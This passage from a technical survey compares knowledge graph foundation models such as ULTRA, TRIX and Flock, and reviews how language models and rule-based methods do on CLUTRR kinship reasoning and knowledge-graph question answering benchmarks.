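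An ordinary graph neural network can process this format if markers show which entity and which relation the query concerns. However, the converted graph has about 20 times as many nodes, and each step in the original graph becomes two. Pradel trained five standard networks on one graph of 4,245 facts, FB15k-237 v1, for 30 minutes each on one graphics card. A graph attention network performed best.

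### Results on graphs outside the pretraining set

The next table compares MRR on the same 54 graphs. The column headings describe how benchmark designers split each graph for models that train on it. The zero-shot systems were not trained on any of these graphs. The fine-tuned systems were pretrained, then trained briefly on each target graph.

| System | New entities and relations (23) | New entities (18) | Transductive (13) | All 54 |
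|---|---|---|---|---|
| ULTRA, trained only on the target graph | 0.392 | 0.402 | 0.384 | 0.393 |
| ULTRA, zero-shot | 0.345 | 0.431 | 0.312 | 0.366 |
| TRIX, zero-shot | 0.368 | 0.455 | 0.339 | 0.390 |
| Flock, zero-shot | 0.369 | 0.456 | 0.340 | 0.391 |
| ULTRA, fine-tuned | 0.397 | 0.442 | 0.379 | 0.408 |
| TRIX, fine-tuned | 0.401 | 0.459 | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Flock, fine-tuned | 0.417 | 0.473 | 0.383 | 0.427 |

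Without training on the target graphs, TRIX and Flock match an ULTRA network trained from scratch on each one. Pretraining helps most when the target graph is small and has little to learn from. On the larger transductive graphs, training on the target graph still gives better results.

Galkin and colleagues also compared ULTRA with the best published result on each of 40 graphs. Zero-shot ULTRA averaged 0.395, compared with 0.344 for the published systems. Some of those baselines were weak, and on two small graphs ULTRA scored almost three times as high as the baseline. The comparison with the same network trained from scratch is therefore more informative.

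Flock's ability to separate relations with the same role made little difference to its zero-shot average, which is 0.001 above TRIX's. This ability helped more on Metafam, a benchmark with deliberately conflicting relations, where Flock's MRR was about double ULTRA's and 40% above TRIX's. Flock did less well on large graphs after fine-tuning, probably because its sampled walks can miss the right entity.

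Pradel compared reification with the other systems on 25 graphs that all the papers had used, 12 with new entities and 13 with both new entities and new relations. *Geometric Structural Knowledge Graph Foundation Model* (Xin, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2025) introduced Gamma, another variant of ULTRA. Gamma combines four kinds of multiplication in its messages.

| System, zero-shot | MRR on 25 graphs |
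|---|---|
| TRIX | 0.462 |
| Flock | 0.457 |
| Gamma | 0.451 |
| ULTRA, published scores | 0.447 |
| Reification with a graph attention network | 0.434 |
| ULTRA, run again by Pradel | 0.430 |

The two ULTRA rows are different implementations of the same system, and their scores differ by more than ULTRA's published score differs from Gamma's. Small differences between these systems are therefore weak evidence that one design is better. The reification result is more striking, because a standard network came close to ULTRA after training on less than 1% as many facts.

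On a wider set of 40 graphs, reification had a mean MRR of 0.356 and Pradel's run of ULTRA had 0.373. One graph, FBNELL, accounts for more than half of this gap. Five of its entities appear in no given fact, so they receive no messages and their vectors keep their starting values. With those values, the five happened to rank above every other candidate for every query. Reification's MRR on FBNELL was 0.106, compared with 0.473 for ULTRA.

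### How new the test graphs are

Pradel counts 27 of the 40 graphs as coming from families that ULTRA also trained on, mainly Freebase, WordNet and Wikidata. ULTRA stores no vectors for Freebase relations, but it has adapted to the way they connect. On the 13 graphs from families new to both systems, reification scored 0.361 and ULTRA 0.362. Pradel chose to report this subset after seeing the results, and nine of the 13 graphs come from NELL.

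Pradel's test furthest from the training data used relational databases. Rows become entities, and each column that points to rows in another table becomes a relation. On a Formula 1 database, a reified model pretrained on three knowledge graphs ranked the right driver or constructor in the top ten for 78% to 100% of queries, depending on the column. Models trained only on FB15k-237 v1 scored 0% on the same columns. For columns that point to races, even the model pretrained on three graphs did little better than chance, since the links alone do not distinguish one race from another.

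Some of the tests are also easy to pass without using relations. Zhou and colleagues trained models on the English version of DBpedia and tested them on the French one, with 50 false candidates per query. ULTRA's Hits@10 was 98.7%, but a network that ignored relation labels and used distances between entities reached 93.0%. When trained on DBpedia and tested on Wikidata, the same two systems scored 92.0% and 40.6%, so only the second test shows that relations matter. Shomer and colleagues found the same pattern with PageRank.

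### More training graphs can hurt

Zhou and colleagues concluded that double equivariance is necessary for this kind of transfer but not sufficient. They divided Wikidata into graphs on separate topics, trained ULTRA on some and tested it on four others: art, awards, education and health care. These are the average Hits@1 scores, in percent, against 50 false candidates:

| Training topics | Predicting the entity | Predicting the relation |
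|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 67.2 | 77.2 |
| Infrastructure, science, sport | 67.0 | 79.3 |
| Infrastructure, science, locations | 63.1 | 22.4 |
| Infrastructure, science, sport, taxonomy | 66.9 | 76.7 |

Replacing sport with locations lowered both scores, drastically so for relations. Zhou and colleagues suggest that patterns in the locations graph conflict with those in the others. The network cannot use the names to tell the topics apart, so it has to fit all of them with one set of weights.

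ULTRA also gained little from additional topics, and Galkin and colleagues saw no improvement beyond three pretraining graphs. TRIX and Flock improved with more graphs. On the same Wikidata topics, TRIX's Hits@10 rose from 41.3% with one training graph to 48.3% with four.

The false facts used in training may be another weakness. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Knowledge Graph Foundation Models via Enhanced Negative Sampling*, note that systems of this type train against false facts made by random replacement, many of which are easy to reject. They improved several systems by drawing more of the replacement entities from those that occur with similar relations.

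### A panel of 57 graphs

Cagiano and colleagues, whose path encoders failed on long CLUTRR chains, also tested whether a table-based predictor could improve on ULTRA. For 64 test facts in each of 57 graphs, every entity was a candidate for each end of the fact. Each candidate had a table row with columns for its relation, its neighbours, the paths between the two entities, statistics of the whole graph, and ULTRA's score. TabPFN-3 ranked the candidates using up to 200 true and 200 false examples from the same graph.

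With all these columns, TabPFN-3 did worse than ULTRA alone on 48 of the 57 graphs, even though ULTRA received no labelled examples. Logistic regression with only the ULTRA score column reproduced ULTRA's ranking exactly, so passing the score through a table did not in itself cause the drop. Adding ULTRA's score to the local columns raised MRR by 0.048 to 0.129, depending on the predictor and on how Cagiano and colleagues chose the false examples. Adding the local columns to ULTRA's score changed MRR by −0.039 to +0.064, and none of these changes remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

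The average result depended on the weighting. The 57 graphs belong to 16 families, and the graphs in each family share a source. TabPFN-3 beat ULTRA by 0.006 in MRR when every family counted equally, but lost by 0.035 when every graph did. Most of this difference comes from Metafam, a family of one graph, which has a weight of 1/16 in the first average and 1/57 in the second. Without Metafam, the family average falls to −0.041, which implies that TabPFN-3 was ahead by about 0.7 on that graph. The medians depend less on the weighting, at −0.034 by family and −0.039 by graph.

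The averages over 54 graphs have the same problem. They count each graph equally, so sources that benchmark designers have split into many graphs get the most weight.

### Whether this is still rule learning

None of these systems writes down a rule. What carries over is a procedure, which works out how the relations of a new graph connect and then combines paths accordingly. The closest equivalent in logic is a template with variables for the relations:

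Q(X, Y) ← R(X, Z) ∧ R(Z, Y)

The template would apply whenever Q and R connect the way grandparent and parent do. Neural theorem provers fill in such templates by training on one graph, whereas ULTRA has to choose suitable relations for each query from the given facts alone, without changing any weights. The tests measure only rankings, so they do not show whether ULTRA follows anything as simple as this template.

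Morris and colleagues define soundness for rules about fixed relations, so their definition does not cover this case either. A template can also be right for one graph and wrong for another with the same structure. Suppose a railway graph records that four stations follow one another on a line and that an express train runs from the first to the third. These facts have the same structure as the family graph. If ULTRA ranks Eva first as Ben's grandchild, it must also rank the fourth station first as the destination of an express from the second, whether or not such a train exists.

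## Tests in which the facts must be read from text

CLUTRR presents each puzzle as a short story as well as a graph. A system that receives the graph can fail only at reasoning, but one that starts from the story can also misread the facts, and accuracy alone does not distinguish the two errors. For example, a story might say that Frank went fishing with his father, Brett, and his brother, Boyd, who brought his son, Jim. A system that takes Frank for Brett's father has misread a fact, while one that gets all three facts right but concludes that Boyd is Brett's brother has combined them wrongly.

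### Misreading and wrong composition

One way to separate them is to let a language model extract the facts and then apply correct rules with an ordinary program. Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting and Following Paths for Robust Relational Reasoning with Large Language Models*, did this on about 1,050 CLUTRR stories with chains of two to ten facts. Their program finds every path between the two people in the question and applies kinship rules that human experts wrote. Later versions of the paper added newer models. The table compares this method with asking the model directly, in percent:

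| Model | Asked directly | Its extracted facts plus expert rules |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 24.2 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 45.5 | 67.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 47.9 | 67.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning (2025) | 28.6 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning (2025) | 73.2 | 72.3 |

The expert rules more than doubled the score of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so most of the errors they removed were composition errors. With medium reasoning, GPT-5 did as well without the rules. In every row, more than a quarter of the stories were still answered incorrectly with correct rules. Typical extraction errors were a wrong gender, a missing relation or the wrong person. In 39 stories, GPT-4o's extracted facts contained no path between the two people. The scoring is lenient, since the program may return several relations and gets credit if one of them is right.

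Some of the remaining errors come from the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues found several wrong or incomplete labels. Jwa, Oh and colleagues (2026, *Less but Sufficient*) report that about 47% of the CLUTRR questions they used involve a combination of relations, such as the spouse of a grandchild, that can have another answer because of step-relatives or in-laws.

Jwa and colleagues removed most of the difficulty of reading by putting each fact in its own sentence. GPT-5 with reasoning gave the benchmark's answer on 91.7% of 264 such puzzles, which had chains of at most eight facts. It scored 44.7% when the prompt also let it reply that the facts were insufficient or contradictory, and 89.0% when the benchmark's rules were added to that prompt. GPT-5 therefore seems to combine the facts well but does not always rely on CLUTRR's conventions unless the prompt states them.

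Newer models also do well on short puzzles with plainly stated facts. Pashby (2026), in *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, wrote 500 kinship puzzles in two versions. One uses ordinary words, for example "Ben is a parent of Eric" and "Julia and Ben are siblings". The other uses invented words and defines them, so that nuk(x, y) means that x is a parent of y. The first two columns of scores are for models that answered without visible reasoning, and the last two for models that could use up to 512 tokens of reasoning, all in percent:

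| Model (2026) | Ordinary words | Invented words | Ordinary, with reasoning | Invented, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 98.4 | 93.0 | 96.8 | 95.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.2 | 86.2 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 96.8 | 70.2 | 99.8 | 98.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.6 | 29.0 | 83.6 | 84.8 |

A rule does not depend on what its relations are called, so a system that only applied rules would score the same in both versions. All four models did worse with invented words when they answered without visible reasoning, but reasoning nearly closed the gap. Part of Qwen3.8-27B's deficit arose because many of its answers, such as "grandchild", were not on the list of accepted relations.

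### Reason Popper-ly: checking each step against a table

In *Reason Popper-ly*, Chen and Ma (2026) have a language model do both the reading and the reasoning, but check the reasoning against a table of kinship rules. They used 3,073 CLUTRR stories and reserved 200 of them, each with two facts, for learning the table.

The models wrote out their reasoning and marked each step as stated in the story or inferred from earlier steps. Each inference that combined two steps gave a claim such as "a son's brother is a son". The claim became a positive example if the model's final answer was right and a negative one otherwise. Popper, an inductive logic programming system, then searched for a table that fitted the examples, using each failed candidate to rule out others.

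If a model misreads a fact but combines the facts correctly, its final answer is wrong, and a correct rule can become a negative example. Chen and Ma compared the learned table with the benchmark's own rules and added any that were missing. The results therefore measure how useful a complete table is, not whether Popper can recover the rules from the models' reasoning.

At test time, the program looks up every inferred step in the table. Suppose a model has written that Frank is Brett's son, that Boyd is Frank's brother, and that Boyd is therefore Brett's brother. The table gives "son" for a son's brother, so the program corrects the step to "Boyd is Brett's son" and deletes everything after that step. The model continues from there, and the program repeats the check until it finds no violations. If the table has no entry for a pair of relations, the program leaves the step unchanged.

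Chen and Ma compared this method with the model's own step-by-step reasoning and with a pipeline in which the model only extracts facts. The pipeline searches for a path between the two people and applies the same table along it. These are the accuracies, in percent, on chains of eight to ten facts:

| Model | Reasoning alone | Extraction, then rules | Checked and repaired reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
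| Llama 3.2 3B (2024) | 18.7 | 33.5 | 42.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B (2026) | 19.1 | 46.7 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 4 E4B (2026) | 14.4 | 42.2 | 62.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | 56.9 | 66.8 | 71.4 |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 59.9 | 69.5 | 75.1 |

On chains of two or three facts, the pipeline was level with the repair method or slightly ahead for three of the five models. It falls behind on longer chains because it needs every fact on the path. If a model reads each fact correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all the facts right in 90% of two-fact chains but only 63% of nine-fact chains. The pipeline cannot go back to the story after extracting the facts, whereas in the repair method the model still has the story when it rewrites the later steps, so it can recover a fact it missed. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, however, the repair method leads the pipeline by only about five points,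 and their scores varied by about three to eight points between test folds.

Among the errors the program found, the most common in small models was combining two relations wrongly (43% to 49%). For GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, about three quarters were failures to reverse a relation. For example, the story may state that Mildred is Gerald's daughter when the next step needs the fact that Gerald is her father. This error falls between misreading the text and combining relations wrongly. Very few errors came from facts that the story did not support, but the program misses such a fact if the model then combines it correctly.

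A language model can also generate the rules without a separate rule learner. In *Large Language Models can Learn Rules* (2023), GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 generated rules from CLUTRR examples with two or three facts. On test chains of two to ten facts, given as graphs, the rules raised average accuracy by 11 to 16 percentage points. The rules learned from graphs also helped GPT-4 on the written stories.

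### Cold attention beside a language model

Mohsenvand (November 2026) used a language model only to read the text and left the reasoning to the cold attention layer, which joins facts through an intermediate person. The language model was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from 2024, and its weights stayed fixed. For every two people mentioned near each other, it named one of 20 relations or answered "unknown", and the layer took these answers as input.

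The layer solves nearly all CLUTRR puzzles given as graphs, but it solved only 34.6% of the test stories when it relied on the language model to read them. The language model did about as well reasoning step by step without the layer (33.3%). It read 88.6% of the stated relations correctly, but it also reported a relation for 31% of the pairs for which the story stated none. The layer stores facts as yes or no, so a false "yes" counts as much as a true one and can lead to further false conclusions.

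Mohsenvand's first remedy was to use the reader's confidence. Each fact that the reader predicts with probability p gets a penalty of −log p, and the layer chooses the answer whose facts have the lowest total penalty. Suppose the reader gives 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 to the three facts that imply Jim is Brett's grandson, and 0.3 to the false fact that Jim is Brett's nephew. Using natural logarithms, the penalties are 0.11 + 0.22 + 0.11 = 0.44 for "grandson" and 1.20 for "nephew", so the layer chooses "grandson". This change raised accuracy to 56.5% without further training.

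The second remedy was a small trainable reader between the language model and the layer, with 75,285 weights. It learned only from the answers to the training stories, which had chains of two to four facts. Accuracy rose to 64.6%. These are comparable scores on the same test file, with the models' own reasoning or facts and no hand-written rules:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B alone, step by step (2024) | 33.3% |
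| Llama 3 70B, with paths extracted first (2024) | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o, with paths extracted first (2024) | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with cold attention (2026) | 64.6% |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning (2025) | 73.2% |

The comparison favours cold attention in one respect, because Mohsenvand trained the reader and the layer on CLUTRR stories, while the other models had at most a few examples in the prompt. The combined system also did worse on longer stories, scoring 89.8% on validation stories of the same lengths as the training stories and 56% on test stories with ten facts.

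After training, the reader gave better answers but named only 76.5% to 79.1% of the stated relations correctly, down from 88.6%. It had learned to use some relation names with the wrong meanings, including names of relations that no story states, because the layer's rules still derived the right answers from them. Training on answers alone does not ensure that the intermediate facts are true, so a user could not rely on the extracted graph for other questions.

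No scores on CLUTRR's stories appear to be available for GPT-6 Astra or other leading models of late 2026. But Mohsenvand tested GPT-6 Astra on textbook algorithms, such as sorting and searching a graph, with the inputs written out as text. When each input had 16 items, it answered all 64 questions correctly, and when each had 64 items, it answered 63 of 64 correctly. This suggests long chains of exact steps are not a serious obstacle for it, but the inputs left no room for misreading.

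### A thousand statements and a proof for every size

Simpler text allows a much stronger test of generalisation to longer inputs. Mohsenvand generated lists of statements such as "Maria Lopez is the mother of Tom Baker" and asked whether one person was another's ancestor. The layer trained on lists of at most 16 statements, written in six wordings. The test lists had up to 1,000 statements and included two new wordings.

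With Qwen2.5-7B as the reader, the layer answered every test question correctly at every size in all six training runs. Without the layer, Qwen2.5-7B did no better than chance with 64 or more statements, and scored 44% with 1,000. It read 24,190 of the 24,192 test sentences correctly, so it failed almost entirely at combining the facts.

The system relied on the text's regular wording to read the facts. It grouped sentences with the same wording and took a majority vote on whether the first person named was the parent or the child. When it used its reading of each sentence instead of the vote, accuracy at 1,000 statements was 99.0%, and the only errors were on chains that included a misread sentence.

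Mohsenvand also proved that the trained layers are correct for lists of any length. This was possible because each layer stores only three yes-or-no values for a pair of names, and a "yes" never changes back to "no". A layer's whole behaviour therefore fits in a finite table, and a program can run two checks on that table.

The first check rules out false positives. Suppose the question is whether Ada is an ancestor of Finn in the six-person family. Ada and her descendants, Ben, Dan and Eva, form one group, and Clara and Finn form the other. Since the answer is no, no statement names anyone in the first group as a parent of anyone in the second. Every list with the answer no can be divided in this way, however long it is, and then contains only a few kinds of mention. A small template with one mention of each kind therefore stands for all such lists. If the layer answers no on the template,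 it answers no on all of them, because a longer list cannot produce any "yes" value that the template lacks.

The second check shows that the layer finds every true ancestor in time. It tests whether the layer can join two halves of a chain in one loop and store the result in a form it can join again. If it can, the length it covers doubles with each loop, so a chain of 1,000 statements takes about ten loops plus a small fixed number. The same argument holds for chains of any length.

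All 23 layers that had learned the task passed both checks, and the proof assistant Lean confirmed the result for nine of them. The checks rejected all five layers that had not learned it. One of the rejected layers had answered 3,000 random tests correctly when it could run for as long as it needed, but it needed more loops than the system allowed.

The proof has three conditions:

- The family has no cycles, so nobody is their own ancestor.
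- Every statement and question names two different people.
- The layer receives the correct facts from the reader.

Under these conditions, the layer derives every ancestor fact that follows from the statements and no others, so the ancestor rules are sound and complete for it on these inputs. The proof does not cover the results on CLUTRR's stories, where the layer compares costs and the trained reader uses its own codes.

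### Questions over a knowledge graph

Other tests ask questions in ordinary language about facts in a knowledge graph. The graph is too large for a prompt, so a program called a retriever first selects facts for the language model. *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (Cattaneo, Luschi and Justus, 2025) introduces such a benchmark, GTSQA, with 32,099 questions about facts in Wikidata. One asks for the canonization status of Gregory the Illuminator's grandchild, and answering it takes two "child" facts and one "canonization status" fact.

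The 1,622 test questions differ by design from the training questions. In 37.2% of them, the answer needs a relation that does not occur in training, and in 47.3% the needed facts form a new shape. Each test question comes with the exact facts that answer it. GPT-4o-mini (2024) had to answer every test question correctly twice when given these facts, so failures in the main test should mostly come from the retriever rather than the final reasoning.

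GPT-5-mini (2025) wrote the final answers for all retrievers. The table shows how often it gave at least one correct answer, and how many of the needed facts the retriever found, in percent:

| Retriever | Correct answers | Needed facts found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4 | not applicable |
| SR | 51.8 | 30.2 |
| GCR | 56.6 | 40.7 |
| RoG | 67.5 | 54.7 |
| SubgraphRAG | 78.2 | 79.1 |

SR, GCR and RoG predict paths of relations that start from the entities in the question, much as a chain rule specifies a path. SubgraphRAG scores all the facts around those entities at once and keeps the 200 highest-scoring, of which only 1.3% are needed to answer the question. GPT-5-mini performed well despite the irrelevant facts but could not make up for missing ones.

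All four retrievers outperformed GPT-5-mini by a smaller margin when a question had a new relation or a new shape. The path-based systems did poorly on new relations, though GCR was affected least because it can predict only paths that exist in the graph. SubgraphRAG handled new relations well but did worse than RoG on most of the new shapes. It did especially badly on questions that combine two conditions and then take another step, such as "Where was the child of Ada and Leo born?" One cause may be that such shapes do not occur in training.

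Shortcuts in the graph also affect training. Most earlier datasets do not record which facts answer a question, so developers train retrievers on the shortest paths between the question's entities and the answer. The answer to the question about Gregory's grandchild is "saint", but Gregory is also a saint, so the shortest path is the single fact that he is one. When Cattaneo and colleagues trained on the correct facts instead, accuracy rose from 45.3% to 51.8% for SR, from 64.2% to 67.5% for RoG and from 75.1% to 78.2% for SubgraphRAG.

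Results from Jwa and colleagues show that learned question patterns can be narrow. For each new question, their method finds similar training questions and follows the same chain of relations in the graph. On WebQSP, a set of questions that people wrote from web searches, 94.7% of the test questions have a chain that also occurs in training. Another 63 questions have only unseen chains. The method's own check accepted its answers to four of these, and all four were wrong.
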